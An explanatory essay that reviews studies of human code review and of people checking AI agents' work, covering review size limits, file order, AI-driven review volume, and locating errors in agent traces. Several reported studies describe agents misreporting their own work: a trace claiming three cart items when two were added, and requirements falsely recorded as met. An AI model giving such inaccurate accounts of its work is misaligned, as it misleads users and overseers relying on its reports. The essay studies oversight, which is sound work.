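Automated tests can catch some faults in a code change before anyone reads it, whereas finding similar faults in a research report takes a careful reader. People still have to find the faults that the tests miss. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, they do this through pull requests. A developer or an AI agent edits the code and asks to merge the changes into the main version of the program. Another developer reviews the changes and can approve them, request revisions or leave comments. The author revises the code and the reviewer looks again, until someone merges the change or gives up on it.

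The reviewer sees a list of the changed files, with the lines the author added and removed in each one and some unchanged lines around them for context. Most review tools sort the files alphabetically, so Controller.java comes before Model.java even if the important edit is in Model.java. Files the author didn't touch are not in the list, although the change may break code in one of them.

### Where the 400-line limit comes from

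Developers often hear that a change should have no more than 200 to 400 lines. This advice comes from a study at Cisco that Smart Bear, a company selling code review software, finished in 2006. The study covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months, according to the company's account on CM Crossroads. Reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a change had more than 200 lines. Smart Bear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. The company's book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, describes a similar limit of 250 lines in an IBM review procedure from 1976.

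Smart Bear treated defects found per line as a measure of how well people reviewed. But this number also depends on how many defects the code contained:

defects found per line = defects present per line × share of defects found

Nobody at Cisco knew how many defects were present. In these invented examples, both large changes give the same result per line, but only one of them had a worse review:

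| | Small change | Large change, hurried review | Large change, mostly renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defects present | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Defects found | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Found per 1,000 lines | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Share found | 50% | 20% | 50% |

Smart Bear ran into this problem in its own data. In about 15% of the reviews, authors had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. The company considered whether the authors had already fixed their mistakes while writing the notes, or whether the notes had stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. After reading 300 of these reviews, it favoured the explanation that authors had fixed their mistakes. It therefore took a low defect count as a sign of good code when authors had written notes, but of poor reviewing when changes were long. Smart Bear doesn't describe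 a similar check of the long changes.

The general advice to keep changes small has better support than the specific limit of 400 lines. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019) cites an experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in which people reviewed small changes significantly better than long, complex ones. But neither source gives a reason to think that reviewing suddenly gets worse past that limit.

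### Files at the end of the list

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, of which only 26,685 had received comments from human reviewers. Among pull requests with up to ten files, files further down the list received fewer comments. This remained true after the researchers accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting, and whether a file contained tests, since test files often come late in the alphabet and attract few comments.

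Reviewers might comment less on later files because they have already made the same point about an earlier one. Fregnan and colleagues checked 100 pull requests and found comments that also applied to later files in only eight. A file may also have no comments because it has no problems, so the researchers ran an experiment with planted defects.

In one experiment, 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a five-file change without being told that it contained two defects. One was in a shop's discount rule. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got 10% off, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program apply two shipping rates to British orders instead of one. About half the participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the others saw these two files swapped.

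| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount defect (found ÷ missed) fell by 64%, from 34 ÷ 22 = 1.55 to 18 ÷ 32 = 0.56. The difference for the missing "break" could easily be due to chance.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two defects required different kinds of effort. An experienced programmer can recognize a missing "break" from the shape of the code, and one participant reported always looking for it. To find the discount defect, a reviewer has to read the documentation, work out what the code does and compare the two. This fits the idea that checks requiring deliberate thought decline more as a task goes on. However, with only two defects and 106 people, the gap between the two effects could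 also be due to chance.

The vigilance decrement may have contributed, but reviewers also gave the last file less time. It was on their screens for an average of 6.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the first. About 73% of reviewers said file position hadn't affected whether they found the discount defect.

The five files had between 44 and 63 lines each, so the whole change was within Smart Bear's 400-line maximum. Staying under that limit therefore doesn't guarantee that every file gets equal attention. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that review tools could put the most critical files first. A team with two reviewers could also ask one of them to start with the last file.

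### File order and later bug fixes

If reviewers miss more defects in later files, those files should need more repairs afterwards. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for this in *Does Order Matter?*, using 756,814 file changes from pull requests in 182 projects. For each one, they checked whether the file's next change, in a later pull request, was a bug fix. It was for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in 30th position.

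This is a very small effect, and position may not be the cause. First files come from pull requests of every size, but 30th files come only from those with at least 30 files, so the comparison partly reflects the size of the change. The measure of bugs is also imprecise, because the researchers identified fixes from words such as "fix" and "error" in the developers' notes, and a later fix may repair something that the earlier reviewer could not have seen.

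The results for size are harder to explain. More than 60% of files from pull requests with two or three files needed a fix next, compared with 35% for those with ten files and over 59% for those with 20 or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Alternatively, developers may make small changes in parts of a program that already have problems. The researchers advise against treating ten files as an ideal size.

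Their data gives clearer evidence of how reviewers spread their attention. Each additional file in a pull request reduced a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. Files that later needed a fix had also been slightly more likely to receive comments, so a file with many comments isn't necessarily safe. Reviewers may have sensed which files were risky without finding the defects, or the files may have been complicated.

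### Splitting a mixed change

Some changes are hard to review because they do two unrelated things. A developer might add a feature and tidy up old code in the same pull request, leaving the reviewer to work out which edits belong to which task. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an experiment that tested whether separating the two tasks helps.

The 28 participants were professional developers and graduate students. They first added features to a small arcade game to learn its code. Then they reviewed about 100 changed lines with three planted defects, spread across seven files. Half received all the changes in one pull request, and the other half received two pull requests, one that added new behaviour for an enemy character and one that reorganized existing code.

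| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 possible | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Splitting the change didn't reliably help people find more defects, suggest more improvements, finish sooner or understand the purpose of the change. Even the result for false alarms is fragile, because it depends on seven comments and the researchers made no correction for testing several outcomes.

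The experiment had only 14 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. An earlier study by Tao and Kim found that students did better on review tasks, in about the same time, when changes were separate. A 100-line change also leaves little room for improvement, so splitting might help more with a change of 2,000 lines. But splitting a large change between several reviewers can hide problems that involve more than one part, as happened when evaluators judged long texts in pieces.

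### More changes than people can read

AI has made the total volume of code a bigger problem than the size of any one change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. By April 2026, active developers were merging an average of 44 a month, up from 21. About 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written, and the median size had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

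The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded from 19% of pull requests to 84%. For every 100 pull requests before the target, the figures imply roughly the following:

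| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with written comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 150 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests tripled. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved twice as many pull requests without comment.

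Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measure doesn't capture unnoticed defects, service failures or hard-to-maintain code.

The rate of reversals can also stay the same while reviewers catch a much smaller share of defects. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a defect, reviewers catch half of them, and developers later reverse a tenth of the ones reviewers missed. That produces five reversals. If AI reduces the number of defective changes to 67 but reviewers catch only a quarter of them, about 50 still get through, and developers still reverse about five. The company's users would be no worse off for now, but they would be relying more on the AI and less on the reviewers.

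### Declining scrutiny or justified trust

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers relax as they get used to agents. It covered 11,429 reviews that 400 people made of agent-written pull requests over about seven months in 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, a rise of 14.5 percentage points. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the rise was 6.7 points. The median size of the changes stayed flat, so shorter changes don't explain the rise.

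Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Yu and colleagues think this points to habituation, because reviewers with good reasons for their trust would approve more often while inspecting the code just as closely. But comments mostly record problems, so reviewers who inspect better code just as closely will also write fewer of them.

The size of the drop in comments fits this objection. The share of reviews that ended without approval fell from 72% to 58%, a relative decline of about 20%. If people rarely comment on code they approve, and commented as much as before on the rest, the number of comments would also have fallen by about 20%.

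The following invented figures show how both explanations can produce the same approval rates. They treat every review without an approval as an objection:

| Out of 100 pull requests | Early reviews | Later, if the code improved | Later, if reviewers relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and approved | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| Flawed but approved | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Flawed and not approved | 72 | 58 | 58 |
| Approval rate | 28% | 42% | 42% |
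| Share of flawed changes caught | 96% | 97% | 77% |

Yu and colleagues also compared agents with human authors in the same projects. Approval of agent-written pull requests rose from 31% in January to 42% in July, while approval of human-written ones fell from 38% to 29% by June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient toward all code. But the agents were updated during those months, so better code could also explain the rise in their approval rate. The researchers had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

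Other evidence about whether people are checking less is mixed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. However, in 40% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it. Agents' work therefore got either more or less independent review than people's work, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

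Deciding what counts as a human review is also difficult. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests from projects that had both. Its figures imply that people helped review about 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on agent-written code were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix something, compared with 2% for human-written code.

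Reviewers provide the most direct evidence that scrutiny has declined. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those asked to compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Similarly, 60% said changes were too large more often, and 13% said less often. About 9% of the people contacted responded, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to respond. But developers who were reviewing less only because they had learned to trust AI would have little reason to say that their reviews weren't thorough enough.

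Workload probably explains the decline better than habituation does. In the same survey, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Comments per line have the same weakness as Smart Bear's defects per line, because better code would also attract fewer comments.

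Some of the trust may still be justified. If agents now make fewer mistakes, reviewers should approve more of their work, and a team with limited time should spend less of it on routine changes. But reviewers judge an agent partly by the defects they find in its code. A reviewer who looks less closely finds fewer defects, so the agent seems more reliable and she has a reason to look even less closely. And if she approves a change only because the agent is usually right, her approval adds no information about that change.

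A team could test whether its trust is justified by planting defects in a random sample of agent-written changes and tracking what share reviewers catch over time. It would remove any missed defects before the code goes into use. Bodkin and colleagues propose a different check for AI companies, in which independent auditors would pick important pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If nobody could explain how the code behaves, work on it would stop until someone could. This would reveal approvals by people who hadn't understood what they were approving, though it wouldn't measure how many defects reviewers catch.

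## Reviewing the record of a multi-step task

A reviewer can judge a finished code change without knowing how the author wrote it. Many other tasks leave less to inspect. An AI agent that compares ticket prices on several websites may return a single number. A reviewer then has to repeat the work or read the trace to judge whether the number is right. A trace can include the agent's plan, its explanation of each action, the results it received and screenshots of the pages it visited.

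People reviewing a trace can judge whether the result is right, whether each step was right, or where a failure began. Judging the result sometimes takes only a quick test, while judging each step means reading the whole trace. A reviewer looking for where a failure began also has to work out which mistakes mattered. Someone can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, so participants in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) who rejected a solution had to name the step that went wrong.

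### How later steps inherit a mistake

Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a two-night trip for under $700. The agent finds a room listed at $200 and assumes this covers both nights, but $200 is the price per night.

| Step | What the agent does | New mistake? | Depends on the wrong room price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens a list of rooms | No | No |
| 2 | Records $200 as the cost of the room | Yes | – |
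| 3 | Finds a return train ticket for $250 | No | No |
| 4 | Notices it has budgeted food for only one day, and corrects this to $180 for two | No | No |
| 5 | Adds 200 + 250 + 180 = 630 | No | Yes |
| 6 | Confirms that $630 is under $700 | No | Yes |
| 7 | Delivers the plan | No | Yes |

The trip actually costs $830. But a reviewer who starts at step 3 sees an agent that corrects its own mistake, adds accurately and checks the budget. Every step after the second is reasonable if the room costs $200.

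*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real trace with this mistake. Repeated checks missed the wrong price, even though the agent corrected a separate error in the food and activity budget. The paper's 1,140 failed traces averaged 156 steps, and the first decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end.

Errors can also stay hidden for a long time. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failures by agents that operate desktop computers. The median delay between the original mistake and its first clear sign was 17 steps. A sign appeared in 602 of the failures, and in 60% of those it appeared only at the final step.

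### Labelling every step

Reviewers of the trip could reasonably count one wrong step or four, depending on whether they also mark steps 5 to 7 wrong for using the wrong price. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) settled this with a rule that once an agent makes a mistake, every step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. They also used a neutral label for reasonable steps that achieve little, such as trying a valid link and finding the page missing.

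Two experts independently labelled each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 traces. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767. But the traces averaged fewer than nine steps, and the researchers gave the experts official solutions and labels from three AI models, because pilot studies had found that people were less consistent on complex tasks. The final human labels matched the models' only 67% to 72% of the time, so the experts weren't just copying, but two people who see the same wrong suggestion may both accept it. The rule about dependent steps could also raise agreement, because experts who agree on where an error began will often give the same label to every step that follows from it.

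Labelling every step of a longer trace from scratch takes a lot of time. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 traces from coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps. At one minute per step, a single reviewer would need more than 1,050 hours. The researchers had an AI model draft the labels and cite evidence, then two people independently reviewed each failed trace and made the final decisions. The reviewers' agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 for the main labels. Both started from the same draft, so they might have agreed less without it.

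### Finding where a failure began

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical error as the earliest step where a correct action, followed by correct work, would have turned failure into success. In the trip example, this is step 2. Rechecking the room price at step 6 would also have saved the plan, which is why the definition specifies the earliest step.

Reviewers can look for the first mistake by working backwards. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators started from a failed test, found the step that produced the error, and asked which earlier decision had led to it. They repeated this until they found no earlier mistake. This method requires knowing that something failed, and a reviewer can't tell that from the trip's $630 total.

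People agree much less about the critical error in some long traces than in short ones:

| Traces | Average length | Agreement on the critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service and similar tasks (Qi and colleagues) | 29 steps | Kappa 0.91 |
| Coding tasks (Qi and colleagues) | 120 steps | Kappa 0.67 |
| Five mixed sets of tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 156 steps | Same step 40% of the time |

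Two people would rarely pick the same step out of 120 by chance, so kappa and plain agreement should be close here. But the rows also differ in the kind of task, and the last row comes from different annotators with different instructions, so length may explain only part of the fall in agreement.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, annotators who disagreed usually chose steps that were far apart. Of 310 pairs of verdicts, 40% were for the same step and another 10% were within five steps of each other, but 38% were more than 20 steps apart, probably because the annotators had blamed different mistakes.

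Long traces contain many errors. Qi and colleagues examined 50 failed traces and found an average of 7.6 errors in each. Of the non-critical errors, the agents later repaired 62%, and another 7% had no effect. The remaining 31%, about two per trace, lasted until the end. A reviewer therefore has to find the errors and then follow each one to see what became of it.

Reviewers can agree closely and still mark the wrong step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared a human reader's labels with the agent's chance of success at different points in 40 traces. The reader, who had a software background and didn't know which runs had failed, avoided marking errors in successful runs. But in the failed runs, the reader mostly marked steps where the chance of success had already fallen or didn't change.

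This evidence comes from one person, and the test can miss a real mistake. If an agent almost always reads nightly prices as totals, its chance of planning the trip correctly is low from the start, and making that error at step 2 barely changes it. A reader who marked step 2 would still have found the mistake that needs fixing.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also found reasons to doubt human labels. They had an AI model locate the origin of the error in 88 failed runs that people had already labelled. The model chose an earlier step than the people had in 37 of them, often because the agent's plan already contained the wrong assumption that the human-labelled step acted on. The two choices were within one step of each other in 66% of the shorter runs and 45% of the longer ones. These figures don't show whether the model or the people were right,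 because the two were answering slightly different questions and the researchers report checking by hand only the 11 runs where the model chose a later step.

A text search produced firmer evidence. In 25 of the 58 longer runs in the full collection, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent wrote. The human labels blamed a different agent in 21 of these 25 runs. That agent may well have made an earlier mistake, but the labels do not show that the filter stopped the agent in charge.

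### What users miss in a trace

Most users only need to decide whether to accept the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well traces help with that decision. Each study had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two. The comparisons between displays are therefore very uncertain.

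In the first study, people ran several tasks at once with an agent that operates a web browser. They could see each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one, and only three of the six users noticed. One person ordering food believed an entry in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart, when it had added only two. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

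The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. The full trace was also available. The published percentages imply these counts:

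| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

Overall accuracy with the displays was 57%, 63% and 77%. But people used each display for a different set of three tasks, so the tasks done with the specification may have been easier.

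The participants' reasons are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The trip plan's process would easily seem reasonable too, since a sensible person would also look up prices, add them and check the budget.

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace and highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The second and third rows below are counts that the published averages imply:

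| | Ordinary trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| All correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 4.5 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Average confidence after missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught as many wrong answers with the new design as without it. They seemed to catch them faster, but the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero. When they missed an error, they seemed surer of the wrong answer with the new design, but the interval for that increase only just excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors per design. If the increase is real, it matters because a user who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to check it again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements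 contributed. The new design also ticked requirements that the trace falsely recorded as met.

### When the visible checks pass

People can also be confident and wrong about very short work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to write single Python functions. In some tasks the researchers planted a silent defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

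Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). Each task was a single function, so length can't explain these failures. The study shows how much people rely on visible checks, but it doesn't test whether they do worse on longer work.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code after they had found the problem, so making everyone spend twice as long might not help much. Most people who failed had tried to check the code in some way:

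| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Used only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

One function was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to ask how this particular function could go wrong.

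Participants improved after they saw how their first three solutions had done. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but were better at recognizing the defect in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The success rate also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall 39% reflects the choice of defects as much as the participants' ability.

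### Full traces and summaries

A full trace contains most of the available evidence, but people dislike reading it. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants ranked the full trace worst on average for overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the displays on how well they supported checking put it first.

A summary is quicker to read but can omit the step that matters. "Found a room and a train within budget" would be a fair summary of the trip trace, but it leaves out the mistake. A list of assumptions could help by stating that $200 covers both nights, but only if whoever writes the list recognizes this as an assumption. The researchers wrote their lists by hand, and automatically generated lists might miss more assumptions.

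Neither kind of display is good at showing what an agent didn't do. Every participant in the third study thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

Summaries are safer as a guide to the full trace than as a replacement for it. Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators AI-written summaries that described what happened in each part of a trace but did not suggest why the task failed. The annotators had to support their verdicts with evidence from the full trace. They still often disagreed, so navigating the trace was only part of the difficulty.

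For the trip, a reviewer could start with the three figures that the result depends on. Comparing each one with the page it came from would reveal the wrong room price in a few minutes. Rereading the agent's reasoning might never reveal it, and a random 10% of the steps in a long trace would include the critical step only 10% of the time.

### Reviewing during the task or afterwards

Some mistakes are too harmful to discover only after the task is finished. Fan and colleagues give the examples of an agent sending a wrong email or deleting an essential file. Someone watching the agent might stop it in time.

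Few people can watch that closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi accept in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that watching can catch mistakes early, but argue that agents produce material faster than users can review it. Frequent requests for approval also lead people to stop paying attention to what they approve. The developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly glanced at their agents or didn't watch at all. They noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Many gave agents small tasks and reviewed the output at the end, which is reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo.

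Someone watching live also has less evidence than a later reviewer. When the agent records the $200 room, an observer can't yet see anything wrong. In most of the failures Hu and colleagues studied, the first clear sign of trouble came at the very end. A later reviewer who knows the task failed can work backwards from that sign.

Wang and colleagues' AI annotator found that 72% of 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. However, the annotator had the complete trace and the run's outcome, which makes such evidence much easier to recognize.

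A compromise is to pause the agent before actions that are hard to undo and leave the rest for review afterwards. Before the agent pays for the room, it could show the user the listing, the number of nights and the total. The mistake from step 2 would still cost nothing to fix, and the user would have one specific thing to check. These pauses would have to be rare, though, or users might approve the actions as readily as most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command.
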